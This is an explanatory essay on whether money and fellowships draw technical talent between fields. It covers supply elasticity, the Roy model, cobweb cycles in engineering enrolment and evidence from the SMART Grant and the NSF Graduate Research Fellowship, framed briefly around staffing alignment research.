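# Do money and fellowships move technical talent between fields? The evidence and what it means for staffing alignment research

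## What it means for money to move people between fields

When governments, charitable foundations and companies want more scientists, engineers or mathematicians to work on a particular subject, they usually offer money through higher salaries, prizes or fellowships, which support a person through a period of study or research. The United States government did this on a large scale after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. More recently, funders have begun paying people to enter alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and detecting when they do not. The companies that build the most capable AI models want to hire many of the same people.

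A funder can spend a great deal on a field without adding anyone to it. The economist Paul Romer points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If the number cannot change, every extra dollar goes to higher salaries. Labour economists use supply elasticity to measure how much the number does change.

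### Supply elasticity

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of people entering a field, job or programme when its pay rises by one per cent:

elasticity = (percentage change in people) ÷ (percentage change in pay)

If a 10% raise brings in 5% more people, the elasticity is 0.5. In Romer's worst case, the number of people stays the same whatever the pay, so the elasticity is zero. The pay that matters is relative pay, which is pay in the field divided by what the same person could earn in the next best alternative. If rival employers match a raise at once, relative pay doesn't change, and there is little reason to expect anyone to move.

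Money can affect three decisions, each with its own elasticity. Entry is a student's choice of field. Switching is an established researcher's move to another field, which means giving up some of the skill and standing built up in the old one. Staying is a worker's decision not to leave. Entry responds slowly to pay because students take years to graduate, and the delay can produce alternating shortages and surpluses (cobweb cycles). Switching seems to be uncommon. Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, traced science and engineering graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the classes of 2006 to 2008. Of those who began their careers in science or engineering, nearly 90% were still there in 2014. This is consistent with a low elasticity of switching, but Shu did not measure how people would have responded to higher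 pay.

Senior academics also responded less to pay than junior ones in Goolsbee and Syverson's estimates for American universities. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024), a survey of employers' power over wages, reports that the labor supply elasticity facing a single university fell from 7.7 for assistant professors, the most junior rank, to 3.0 for associate professors and 1.8 for full professors.

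Researchers rarely observe the full response to higher pay at once, so they estimate its parts and combine them. In a Mexican experiment that Azar and Marinescu describe, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi randomly varied the salary that recruitment sites advertised for public-service jobs. The higher salary, a third above the lower one, drew 26% more applications and raised the rate at which job offers turned into filled posts by 35%. Together these effects produced about 70% more recruits, an elasticity of around 2.15. Other economists estimate how much less often people quit when they earn more.

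An elasticity also depends on who raises the pay, because a single employer can recruit from its competitors while a whole field has to recruit from outside. In a study also covered by Azar and Marinescu's survey, Caldwell and Oehlsen gave Uber drivers a temporary raise of 10% to 50% per trip. The elasticity of hours was 0.8 for drivers who could not work for Lyft, a rival ride-hailing company, and 1.5 for those who could. Part of the larger response was driving that Lyft lost. Across the literature, Azar and Marinescu find elasticities of 2 to 6 for single firms and 0.5 to 5 for whole labour markets. Few of those estimates concern scientists, but the distinction applies equally to scientists, because a laboratory that hires well by paying more may have added nobody to its field.

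### Who comes, as well as how many

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy asked which members of a community would hunt and which would fish if each person chose whichever paid better. In what is now called the Roy model, a person with two skills can usually sell only one of them, so people go where their own skills pay most, which is not always where they rank highest in ability.

In a day, Ann can catch fish worth $10 or rabbits worth $14, Ben can catch fish worth $8 or rabbits worth $5, and Carl can catch fish worth $6 or rabbits worth $7. If each does whichever earns more, only Ben fishes, even though Ann is the best at it. If the price of fish rises by 20%, Carl, the weakest at fishing, switches to it because he can now earn $7.20 a day. Ann would earn only $12 from fishing, so she stays with rabbits, and she would switch only if the price rose by more than 40%.

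Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, works out how a raise changes average ability in a field when the population is large. When talent for one field has little to do with talent for another, the people in each field are better at it than the average person. A raise then draws in people less suited to the field than those already there, and average ability falls. But when the same people excel at both fields and one rewards skill much more steeply, the strongest people go to that field and the second is left with people of below-average ability. A general raise in the second field then attracts people better than those already there, so average ability rises. A public laboratory with a flat salary scale, competing with firms that pay their best people several times the normal rate, could well be in this position.

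The model also explains why published pay gaps poorly predict what any one person would gain by moving. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, notes that the gap between hunters' and fishermen's earnings partly reflects who chose to hunt and who chose to fish. Norway allows an unusually clean test because its central admissions system records each applicant's first and next choice of field. Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad (2014), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, compared applicants just above and just below the admission cutoffs. The average pay gap between business and science would have misled applicants whichever of the two they preferred. Those who preferred business gained about $58,000 a year by taking a business degree instead of a science degree. Those who preferred science would have gained only about $5,000 a year by taking business, a difference too small to tell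 from zero.

Earnings do not explain every choice, though. In the same estimates, applicants who completed a humanities degree when business was their next choice earned about $42,000 a year less as a result. Some may have misjudged the job market, but others presumably knew roughly what they were giving up and preferred the subject.

### The compensating differential

Economists call such a sacrifice a compensating differential, meaning the pay a worker gives up or demands because of what a job is like apart from its pay. Danger and night shifts raise the pay an employer must offer, and interesting or worthwhile work can lower it. MIT lecture notes trace the idea to Adam Smith, who held that the advantages and disadvantages of different employments in one neighbourhood must be "either perfectly equal or continually tending to equality". Smith was comparing everything about a job, including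 its pay, so two jobs can be equally attractive even if one pays far less.

This affects elasticity because people differ in how much they care about features of a job other than pay, and those who care most about a field will tend to be in it already at its present pay. A raise therefore has to attract people who like the subject less or have better offers elsewhere. Azar and Marinescu treat these differences in taste as one of the main reasons an employer who pays slightly more than its competitors does not attract all of their staff.

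The differential is hard to measure. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) calls the theory one of the cornerstones of labour economics but reports that estimates of it have had persistent credibility problems. Able workers tend to get both higher salaries and pleasanter conditions, so a simple comparison across jobs can make it look as if better conditions raise pay.

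### What one more person costs

Suppose a field employs 1,000 people at $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million a year. If employers raise everyone's pay by 10% and the supply elasticity is 1, the number of people also rises by 10%. The field now employs 1,100 people at $110,000 each, for a total of $121 million. The extra $21 million added 100 people, at a cost of $210,000 per added person. Of that $21 million, $11 million pays the new people's salaries and $10 million pays for raises for the original 1,000.

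The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let pay be w, the number of people L and the elasticity e. Adding one person raises the headcount by the fraction 1/L. By the definition of elasticity, pay must then rise by the fraction 1/(L × e), which is w/(L × e) dollars. Employers pay that raise to all L people already in the field, at a total cost of w/e. They also pay the newcomer w. So, for small raises:

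cost of one more person ≈ w × (1 + 1/e)

With an elasticity of 1, the rule gives $200,000. The worked example gave $210,000 because a 10% raise is too large for the rule to be exact, and the newcomers receive it too.

| Supply elasticity | People added by a 10% raise | New pay bill | Cost per added person, 10% raise | Cost per added person, very small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | $112.2 million | $610,000 | $600,000 |
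| 1 | 100 | $121 million | $210,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 200 | $132 million | $160,000 | $150,000 |

These costs recur every year for as long as the higher pay lasts. At an elasticity of 0.2, more than four-fifths of the new money goes to people who were already in the field. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that something like this happens when the American government pays for research. He finds that the supply of scientists is quite inelastic and that a significant fraction of the added spending becomes higher wages.

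An employer that hires one more person may pay only part of the total cost. In Azar and Marinescu's simplest model, all employers pay one market wage, and an employer with a tenth of the jobs pays only a tenth of the raise to existing staff. If the elasticity for the whole field is 0.5, hiring one more person costs that employer about 1.2 times the normal salary, but costs all employers together three times the salary. The other employers pay the difference through the raises they must give to keep their own staff.

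The rule also assumes that employers cannot pay newcomers more than existing staff. When they can, the term w/e shrinks or disappears, which is the economic case for signing bonuses and fellowships.

### The added researcher

A fellowship for newcomers doesn't pay people already in the field, but it does pay newcomers who would have entered without it. The relevant measure is the number of added researchers, meaning people who work in the field only because of the programme.

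Suppose 80 people would have entered a field this year anyway. A foundation offers every newcomer $50,000, and 100 people enter. The foundation has spent $5 million to add 20 researchers, or $250,000 each, not counting salaries. The cost per added researcher is the size of the award divided by the share of recipients who entered because of it, so it would have been $50,000 if the award had brought in all 100. A fellowship for newcomers avoids paying incumbents, but it still pays people who would have come anyway, and only good targeting keeps that cost small. A selection committee can easily raise the cost by picking the applicants with the best records and the firmest commitment to the subject, who may well be those who needed the money least.

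Romer describes the same difficulty in government research grants to small firms, where economists call it the problem of additionality. Josh Lerner found that firms with grants grew faster than similar firms without them. But officials had chosen those firms for their promise, so the firms might have grown faster anyway. Scott Wallsten found that firms largely used the grants in place of other funds, so there was little or no net increase in research spending.

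Romer treats this as separate from the question of supply, and a programme can fail on either. A fellowship may change its recipient's mind and still add nobody to the field, if the recipient takes a doctoral place that another capable student would have filled. Evaluators therefore have to count people across the whole field as well as the recipients.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Suppose that over five years pay in some field rises by 10% and the number of people in it by 30%. Dividing 30 by 10 gives an elasticity of 3, but this could be badly wrong. Employers who want more people tend to raise pay and open new posts at the same time. If qualified candidates were already queuing for posts at the old salary, the new posts would have brought many of them in without a raise. The subject may also have become more exciting, so that more people wanted to work in it at any given salary.

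Angrist and Krueger (2001), in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, explain the problem using supply and demand. Each observed combination of pay and number of workers is a point where the two curves cross. When both curves shift from year to year, a line through the points traces neither curve. If only demand had shifted and pay had adjusted freely, dividing the change in workers by the change in pay would correctly measure how supply responds to pay. But an analyst cannot tell from pay and worker numbers alone whether these conditions hold.

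The remedy is to find something that shifts one curve but not the other. In 1928 P. G. Wright estimated the supply elasticity of flaxseed, the source of linseed oil, at 2.4. He used changes in the price of substitutes such as cottonseed, which affected how much flaxseed buyers wanted but not what it cost farmers to grow. Goolsbee and Syverson applied the same logic to professors. When more students apply to a university, it needs more teachers the following year, and the economists measured how much its salaries had to rise. But whatever attracts students to a university might also attract professors, in which case supply has shifted too.

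Angrist and Krueger call it a natural experiment when nature or government policy produces something close to random assignment. For questions about pay, this means a change in pay or funding made for unrelated reasons. Norway's admission cutoffs provide a natural experiment for fields of study. An applicant who narrowly misses a place is much like one who narrowly gets it, so later differences in their earnings come from the field and not from talent or ambition. Kirkebøen and colleagues checked whether applicants bunched just above the cutoffs, which would have suggested that people were manoeuvring their way over, and found no such bunching.

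A natural experiment shows only how the people it affected responded. Crossing the Norwegian cutoff raised the share of applicants who graduated in their preferred field from about 46% to 62%, so the earnings estimates apply only to the roughly one-sixth of applicants whose field depended on the cutoff. A tenured physicist has far more to lose by changing fields than a student choosing a degree, so a funder can't apply an elasticity estimated from one decision to a different one.

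## How students respond to expected pay when they choose a field

Most newcomers to a technical field are students, who choose their subject years before it pays them anything. Economists have studied that choice longest in American engineering, where a bachelor's degree is enough to enter the profession and enrolment has swung widely. Peter Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, counted 78,757 first-year engineering students in 1957, 64,707 in 1962, 51,925 in 1973 and 115,303 in 1982. Changes in the number of young people do not account for the swings. The baby boom was still increasing the number of 18-year-old men when engineering enrolment slumped in the early 1970s, and enrolment kept rising for two years after that number peaked in 1980.

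### The cobweb model

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, attributed swings in the supply and starting pay of new engineers to the four or five years it takes to train one. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the cycle with a hypothetical jump in demand, like the one caused by the founding of NASA in 1958. Colleges cannot produce more engineers right away, so employers raise salaries and complain of a shortage. The high salaries draw more students into engineering. When those students graduate, engineers are plentiful and pay falls. People then talk of a glut, fewer students enrol, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

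To see how large the swings can be, suppose 40,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $60,000. For every $1,000 rise in the starting salary, another 1,000 students choose engineering, an elasticity of 1.5 at these initial values. Every extra 1,000 graduates lowers the starting salary by $500. Demand then jumps, and employers bid the salary for the same 40,000 graduates up to $75,000.

| Graduating class | Starting salary when they enrolled | Number of graduates | Starting salary they get |
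|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $60,000 | 40,000 | $75,000 |
| Year 4 | $75,000 | 55,000 | $67,500 |
| Year 8 | $67,500 | 47,500 | $71,250 |
| Year 12 | $71,250 | 51,250 | $69,375 |

The market is approaching 50,000 graduates at $70,000, and each swing is half the size of the one before because $1,000 of extra pay brings in 1,000 more students, who then push pay down by $500. If they pushed it down by more than $1,000, each swing would be larger than the last. On a graph of supply and demand, the path circles the point where the two curves cross and looks like a cobweb, which is why this is called the cobweb model.

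Freeman estimated that the number of first-year engineering students rises with engineers' starting salaries, falls with pay in other professions and depends on enrolment in previous years. He also estimated that starting salaries rise with national spending on research and development (R&D) and with the output of durable goods such as machinery, and fall with the number of new engineering graduates. Together, these estimates imply that a large graduating class reduces enrolment the following year.

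Syverson repeated Freeman's 1976 analysis on data for 1948 to 1972 and got nearly the same results. After extending the data to 1984, Syverson used the model to predict enrolment in the next two years. It predicted 103,059 for 1985 and 96,067 for 1986, and the true figures were 103,225 and 99,238. Syverson also tried to reproduce an earlier version of the model, which Freeman had published in 1971, for 1948 to 1967. The equations fitted worse than Freeman had reported, and few of the effects were statistically significant. Syverson suspected this was because the data from the years just after the war were poor. R&D spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in starting salaries up to 1972, but both rose for much of that period, so they would have fitted each other closely even if they were unconnected.

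Other professions do not necessarily behave this way. According to Syverson, B. Peter Pashigian found that the supply of lawyers adjusted too slowly to produce a cobweb. Kuehn and Salzman attribute engineering's cycles to its intensive, tightly prescribed curriculum, which delays supply, and to firms' difficulty finding substitutes for engineers, which lets pay rise steeply in the meantime. Physics had its own boom and bust after Sputnik, though the government's budget caused much of it.

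### Whether students look ahead

A cobweb continues only if students keep mistakenly expecting current pay to last. In the example, those who enrol in year 0 expect $75,000 and get $67,500, and those who enrol in year 4 expect $67,500 and get $71,250. A student who noticed the pattern would do better to enrol when pay was low. If all students foresaw how employers and other students would react, 50,000 would enrol in year 0, expecting $70,000 each, and the market would settle in one step. The elasticity is 1.5 in both cases, and only the path to the new level differs.

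Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model that allows students to look ahead. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version, which has four equations:

- Engineers' pay depends on how many engineers are working and on outside influences on demand, such as R&D spending.
- The number of new students depends on the total future earnings they expect from engineering, with later years counting for less, as well as on the appeal of other professions and on the previous year's entry.
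- The number of working engineers equals last year's number, minus those who left, plus the new graduates.
- The last equation describes how students form their expectations of future earnings.

Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students respond to current pay alone, past pay, future pay, or a mixture of past and future. Responding only to current pay produces a cobweb, in which enrolment swings between too high and too low. They concluded that students look ahead, so enrolment should be less volatile than the cobweb model implies. They described enrolment as "remarkably sensitive to career prospects in engineering", and found that a model in which students make some use of forecasts of future demand fits the American data reasonably well. This is a weaker claim than saying that students have perfect foresight.

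Ryoo and Rosen disagree with Freeman partly about what determines starting salaries. In Freeman's model they depend on the size of the latest graduating class, whereas in Ryoo and Rosen's they depend on the size of the whole engineering workforce. If 5% of engineers leave the profession each year, a normal graduating class is about a twentieth of the workforce, and the extra graduates in a class a quarter larger than normal add little more than 1% to it. Pay then barely falls, so the next students have little to react to. How accurate this is depends on how easily employers can replace experienced engineers with new graduates.

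Swings in enrolment cannot show whether students look ahead, because enrolment can swing even when they do. QuantEcon, a project that publishes economic models as computer code, has simulated Ryoo and Rosen's model. The simulated students forecast correctly, yet when pay is very sensitive to the number of engineers, a jump in demand first raises the number of new students and then pushes it below its normal level. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, found something similar for scientists and engineers in Canada. If students forecast rationally, a single improvement in R&D funding raises the number of science graduates, which then falls below its long-run level and stays there for a long time.

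Better evidence on whether students look ahead would come from events they can see before those events change anyone's pay. Ryoo and Rosen find that when many students are already enrolled in engineering, fewer newcomers join them. A student who looked only at today's salaries would have no reason to care how many people were halfway through the degree. Syverson's results for 1948 to 1972 hint at the same thing, since enrolment was lower when a large class had entered two years earlier. But a regular cycle could produce that pattern by itself, and a few decades of annual figures for one country cover only a handful of cycles.

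Both models fit bachelor's degrees in engineering better than doctorates. QuantEcon compared training periods of four, seven and ten years and found that a jump in demand attracts fewer students when training is longer, because more of the jump has faded by the time they qualify. The National Academies add that prospective doctoral students have the most trouble predicting when demand will turn down, and that such turning points show up in the statistics only years later.

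### Estimates from individual choices

Studies of individual students tend to find a smaller response to pay. Beffy, Fougère and Maurel (2012), in *Choosing the field of study in postsecondary education*, used French surveys of young people from 1992 and 1998 to estimate how much expected earnings affect the choice of subject. Their estimate relied on the fact that the rewards of some subjects rise and fall more than those of others over the business cycle. They found a statistically significant but very low elasticity and concluded that, at least in French universities, reasons other than money mattered more.

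In an experiment reported in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) asked students at New York University what they expected to earn with different majors and how likely they were to choose each one. They then told the students what people with those majors really earned and asked again, so they could see how a change in a student's expectations affected that student's plans. The students revised their expectations sensibly. Expected earnings and students' views of their own ability both affected which major they planned to take, but taste for the subject mattered more than either.

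The two interviews also exposed a flaw in simpler comparisons. Students who love economics may expect to do well at it and so to earn more from it. Comparing them with students who expect to earn less from economics makes it look as if the money attracted them, when much of the attraction was the subject. Wiswall and Zafar report that analyses that ignore this link exaggerate the role of earnings. Their own evidence covers only the plans of students at one private university, and those plans can change before graduation.

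Completed degrees are evidence of what students actually do. *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?* (Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein, 2015) compares changes in wages by occupation with the number of degrees American students completed in related subjects between 1982 and 2012. The number of degrees followed wages, most closely those of three years earlier, when the graduates were in their first year. The response varied with how directly a subject led to particular occupations. The three-year lag is consistent with Freeman's model, but it does not show that students are short-sighted. When pay changes slowly, current pay is a sensible forecast of future pay, and students who look ahead may well use it.

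Students may also respond less to expected pay than they used to. Huntington-Klein and Ackert (2018), in *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice*, found that the link between a subject's earnings and the number of students choosing it weakened among people who graduated between 1973 and 2013. The change happened within demographic groups, so a changing mix of students does not explain it. The engineering studies rely heavily on data from before 1990, so they may overstate how strongly students respond today.

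Recessions affect students' choice of field even when the relative pay of different fields doesn't change. *Investment over the Business Cycle* (Blom, Cadena and Keys, 2021) compared groups of American graduates who faced different unemployment rates at the age when most people study. Those who faced higher unemployment chose harder majors with higher wages, better job prospects and a closer link to graduates' later work. Women also moved into male-dominated fields. Recessions may make students value a secure income more, so that the same pay gap draws more of them to better-paid fields. A crash in a single industry instead changes relative pay directly, as the 2008 crisis did for MIT students considering finance.

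The largest response comes from Israel's kibbutzim, cooperative communities whose members traditionally shared their income equally, so a computer scientist took home no more than a kitchen worker. Starting in the late 1990s, many kibbutzim switched at different times to paying people according to what they earned. *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, by Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev, compares young people in kibbutzim that had switched with those in kibbutzim that had not yet switched. The reform greatly increased the share who earned a bachelor's degree, especially in the scientific and technical subjects with the highest expected pay. The increase was mainly in computer science and engineering among men, and in biology, chemistry and computer science among women.

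Higher pay for graduates may not be the whole reason. Under equal sharing, members may have felt they owed it to the community to study, and the reform weakened that feeling. The reform also changed parents' earnings. In a Cato Institute research brief on earlier work, Abramitzky and Lavy acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects, but they find signs that the rewards of education had an influence beyond that of social pressure and that parents' income played only a small part.

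### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure responses to different changes. The kibbutz reform raised the reward for a valuable degree from almost nothing to near its market value, apparently permanently. Students in France and the United States responded to much smaller changes, many of which would have faded before they graduated.

Students who look ahead respond much more to a lasting raise than to a temporary one. If a student expects a 40-year career at level pay and discounts future earnings by 5% a year, the first four years account for about a fifth of the value of career earnings. A 10% rise in engineering salaries that the student expects to disappear after four working years therefore increases career earnings by only about 2%. If the elasticity of enrolment with respect to career earnings is 2, a permanent 10% raise brings in 20% more students and the temporary one about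 4%. An economist who compared enrolment with starting salaries alone would calculate an elasticity of 2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, even though students' preferences were the same. Ryoo and Rosen measure the response to career prospects, which would help explain why they find students more responsive than studies based on year-to-year changes do.

Some of the gap comes from the new jobs that a boom creates along with higher pay, since a student may care more about finding work in the field than about the salary. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) measured demand for the graduates of each major at each American university by combining online job advertisements with data on where its alumni lived. When demand for a major rose by 10%, the number of degrees rose by about 13%, and generally by more over time. This elasticity of about 1.3 is with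 respect to demand for graduates rather than pay, so it can't stand in for a supply elasticity. It also includes the effect of universities' decisions, such as offering more classes, as well as students' choices. The time-series studies of engineers also mix the effects of pay and job openings, since R&D spending raises both.

How a study groups subjects also affects the elasticity it finds. Suppose 5% of students take engineering and 40% take some kind of science, including engineering. If one student in every hundred moves from the humanities into engineering, engineering grows by 20% and science by 2.5%. A narrow field can therefore show a high elasticity even when very few students switch. This is somewhat encouraging for a funder interested in one specialty, though the newcomers may come from neighbouring fields that the funder also values.

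Students' tastes limit their response to pay. A modest raise moves only those who like two subjects about equally, and it may move most of them, leaving few to respond to a second raise. Preparation narrows the group further, since a student who is attracted to engineering but has not studied enough mathematics cannot easily switch into it in the second or third year. Higher pay does not change that in the short run, but a large and lasting rise could lead younger pupils to take more mathematics at school.

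### Paying students to choose science

Between the 2006–07 and 2010–11 academic years, the United States government's National SMART Grant gave low-income students up to $4,000 a year in their third and fourth years of college if they majored in a technical subject or certain foreign languages and kept at least a B average. Students also had to qualify for the federal Pell Grant, which depended on how much the government calculated their families could contribute. Economists could therefore estimate the SMART Grant's effect by comparing students just above and just below the eligibility cutoff, as with Norway's admission cutoffs.

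*SMART Money* (Evans 2013), a working paper that led to a 2017 journal article, applied this test to students at public colleges in Ohio. Students eligible for the grant were no more likely to be majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in their third year than those who just missed it. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects that would matter for policy, at least for students near the income limit.

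The same kind of comparison gave a positive result in Texas, where eligible students at public universities were 3.2 percentage points more likely than ineligible ones to major in a subject that the grant covered. At Brigham Young University, a private university in Utah, the difference was 10.2 points.

The Ohio estimates are precise, so chance is not an obvious explanation for the difference in results. Three other explanations are plausible, but none is established. The Texas figure covers every subject that qualified for the grant, including foreign languages, so it would include a student who switched from history to Arabic, while the Ohio figure covers only STEM. Colleges may also have differed in how well they publicised the grant, and a student who hears of it in the third year has usually chosen a major already. Finally, students who had already taken the introductory courses in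 a science could switch to it easily, and Brigham Young may have had more of these students.

If 20 of every 100 eligible students would have majored in a qualifying subject without the grant, the Texas effect raises that number to 23.2. If each of them receives the full $8,000 over two years, the government spends $185,600 to add 3.2 students, or $58,000 per added student. With the Brigham Young effect, the cost is about $24,000. With Ohio's result, the grant adds no students. Even where grants do add graduates, only some of them will go on to work in the field. Doctoral fellowships raise the same problem at a later stage and with more money per person.

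An unconditional grant may help students into science. *The Price of STEM Success* (2021) reports a randomised experiment at ten two-year and four-year colleges in Wisconsin, where a private programme gave extra money to students from low- and middle-income families whatever their major. By the third year, recipients were much more likely to have stayed in a STEM major or moved into one, although they were no more likely to remain enrolled. The grant did not make science pay better than other subjects. It may have helped by allowing students to work fewer hours in paid jobs and cope with a demanding course. If so, some students leave science because they are short of money while studying, not because the salaries afterwards put them off.

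### Faster routes into computing

A field that can recruit only through its own degree programmes has to wait at least four years for higher pay to bring in new workers. Employers in computing have other options, and the National Academy of Engineering argues that these make boom-and-bust cycles shorter and milder. Since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, firms have been able to hire foreign engineers within about a year. As a result, pay rises less during a boom, which weakens the incentive for American students to enter the field.

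*Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, by Bound, Braga and colleagues, models the American market between 1994 and 2004. In the model, firms can hire new graduates, people with technical training who work in other occupations, or foreigners. If firms had been unable to hire more foreigners than they could in 1994, computer scientists' wages in 2004 would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher, and 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans would have worked as computer scientists. These figures imply that the number of Americans in the occupation would have risen by between 2% and 5% for each 1% rise in pay. That is far more than the studies of degree choice suggest, partly because it includes people who already had technical training and could change jobs without another degree. It also covers ten years, long enough for two classes of students to enrol and graduate. The estimate depends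 on how the model represents these choices, so it is weaker evidence than a count of people who actually moved.

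## Fellowships, bursaries and debt relief

Money paid during training can be worth more to people than the same sum paid later, because they give less weight to income that is years away. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009) calculate in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* that, for a student who discounts future income by 5% a year, a $30,000 fellowship in the first year of graduate study is worth the same as $49,000 received ten years later, or about $130,000 received thirty years later. When future income is discounted in this way, the stipends American scientists and engineers receive as doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers can make up a quarter or more of their lifetime income.

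A fellowship usually carries no obligation beyond the study itself. A conditional scholarship pays for training but becomes a debt if the student does not take the kind of job the funder wants. Loan forgiveness cancels part of a graduate's debt for each year spent in such a job. The best data on fellowships are counts of applications, while studies of conditional scholarships and loan forgiveness track people into their jobs and so come closer to measuring how many workers the money adds.

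### Applications to the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government funder of basic research, has run its Graduate Research Fellowship since 1952. Under the current rules, NSF pays a student $37,000 a year for three years and gives the university another $16,000 a year in place of tuition. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply. Fellows choose their university and have no obligation to stay in science afterwards.

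Freeman and his co-authors had records of more than 200,000 people who applied between 1952 and 2004. To compare the fellowship with what students might earn in a job, they calculated a relative stipend, which is the fellowship's annual value divided by the average annual earnings of college graduates aged 21 to 25. It swung widely because NSF would leave the dollar amount almost unchanged for years and then raise it sharply. Between 1979 and 1991 the stipend went from $3,900 to $14,000, and the number of applicants per science and engineering graduate rose steeply. Over the next eight years the stipend grew by only $1,000 while young graduates' earnings grew by about $7,600, and applicants became scarcer. NSF then doubled the stipend within a few years, and applications nearly doubled.

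The economists ran four regressions to estimate the stipend's effect with other factors held constant. They divided the applicants into nine fields and related the number of applicants in each field and year to the previous year's relative stipend. Every regression also accounted for the number of new graduates in the field and the field's long-run trend.

| Other factors in the regression | Elasticity of applications with respect to the relative stipend | Effect of the other factors |
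|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | |
| Unemployment among graduates aged 21 to 25 | 0.92 | One more percentage point brings about 5% more applicants |
| Unemployment among all graduates | 0.85 | One more percentage point brings just over 10% more applicants |
| Unemployment among all graduates, and awards per graduate in the previous year | 0.77 | 10% more awards per graduate bring about 3.5% more applicants |

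A 10% higher stipend brings in 8% to 10% more applicants. The estimate is lowest when the regression controls for unemployment and the chance of winning, which suggests that these factors explain part of the stipend's apparent effect.

The small standard errors probably make the results look more certain than they are. All nine fields share one stipend, so the 324 observations in the first regression contain only 36 years of stipend history. Most of the variation comes from two large increases, one in the 1980s and one after 1999, and anything else that changed at the same time could explain some of the result.

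The second increase allows a rough check of these elasticities. NSF applications rose 84%, from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004. The relative stipend rose from an average of 72% of young graduates' earnings in 1996 to 1999 to 116% in 2004. With elasticities of 0.77 to 1.00, that should have increased applications by 44% to 60%. The rest of the rise is about what one would expect from a weaker job market and more awards, both of which encourage people to apply.

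The timing of the increase may also bias the estimate. Freeman and his co-authors treat changes in the stipend as a natural experiment, on the grounds that NSF sets stipends as a matter of policy and does not adjust them to the previous year's labour market. But in 1999 an outside committee reviewing the programme noted that applications had been falling, suspected that the low stipend was partly to blame and recommended raising it. The estimate overstates the stipend's effect if applications were about to recover anyway, and understates it if they would have kept falling. Freeman and his co-authors acknowledge in an appendix that their estimates would not be valid if NSF had been setting stipends to get the best applicants it could.

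### Whether the extra applicants were new to science

A higher stipend also changed who applied and who won. A 10% increase led to about 12% more applicants who scored at least 770 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the standard admission test for American graduate schools. The number with very high verbal scores rose by about 13%, but the number with very high undergraduate grades rose by only 4% or 5%. Among the winners, the same increase raised the average quantitative score by 2.9 points and the average verbal score by 3.5 points, but had no measurable effect on grades.

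Increasing the number of awards by ten per cent lowered the winners' average score by only 1.1 points on the quantitative test and 2.2 on the verbal test. Freeman and colleagues calculated that an extra $10 million in 2004, when NSF made 1,020 awards, could have funded 333 more awards or raised everyone's stipend by a third. The additional winners' quantitative scores would have been only about 5 points below those of the existing winners, and their verbal scores 29 points below. Stronger applicants increase the size of a field only if they would otherwise have left it, so a funder who wants more researchers has reason to prefer the extra awards.

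The economists interpret the higher scores using the Roy model. Students who do well on general tests could probably do well in other careers too, so if a bigger stipend attracts such students, it must be drawing them away from those careers or from other academic opportunities. In an earlier draft, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2006) write that higher stipends could attract outstanding students "who would otherwise choose other careers".

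The data do not show that higher stipends drew more students into science and engineering doctorates, because they record only who applied for one fellowship. A student who did not apply may have been on the way to a doctorate with other funding. About two-thirds of American graduate students in science and engineering received a stipend in the 1990s, and the 1999 review found NSF's award well below comparable fellowships. When NSF doubled the stipend, some strong students who would have relied on another award or a university post presumably applied to NSF as well. Similarly, in the Uber experiment, part of the increase in driving for Uber when pay rose came from drivers working less for Lyft. The test scores are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The winners' average verbal score fell from 660 in 1996 to 1999 to 634 in 2000 to 2004, just as the stipend was rising fastest, and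 Freeman and his co-authors say that stipends cannot explain the decline.

Graduate enrolment measures added researchers better than applications do, and it changed much less. The number of American citizens and permanent residents starting full-time graduate study in science or engineering rose 18%, from 49,828 in 1998 to 58,853 in 2004. The number of people finishing bachelor's degrees in these subjects grew almost as fast, so new graduate students rose only from 13.3% to 13.5% of that number.

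The fellowship can't have directly caused even the 18% increase, because the roughly 9,000 extra students were nearly nine times the number of awards NSF made in 2004. It could have had an effect on this scale only if many students enrolled in the hope of winning an award, or if universities and other funders raised their own stipends to keep up. The timing suggests that much of the increase has a simpler explanation, which is that jobs for graduates became harder to find after the dot-com boom collapsed. American enrolment fell in 1999 and 2000, while the stipend was beginning to rise, then grew by 13% in 2002 and 9% in 2003, after the collapse.

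Freeman and his co-authors estimate that enrolment has an elasticity of about 0.4 with respect to the relative stipend, less than half the figure for applications. The estimate uses 18 annual observations and does not allow for unemployment. They call it suggestive and say a proper answer would require studying how students choose between graduate school and other options, and how other funders react to NSF.

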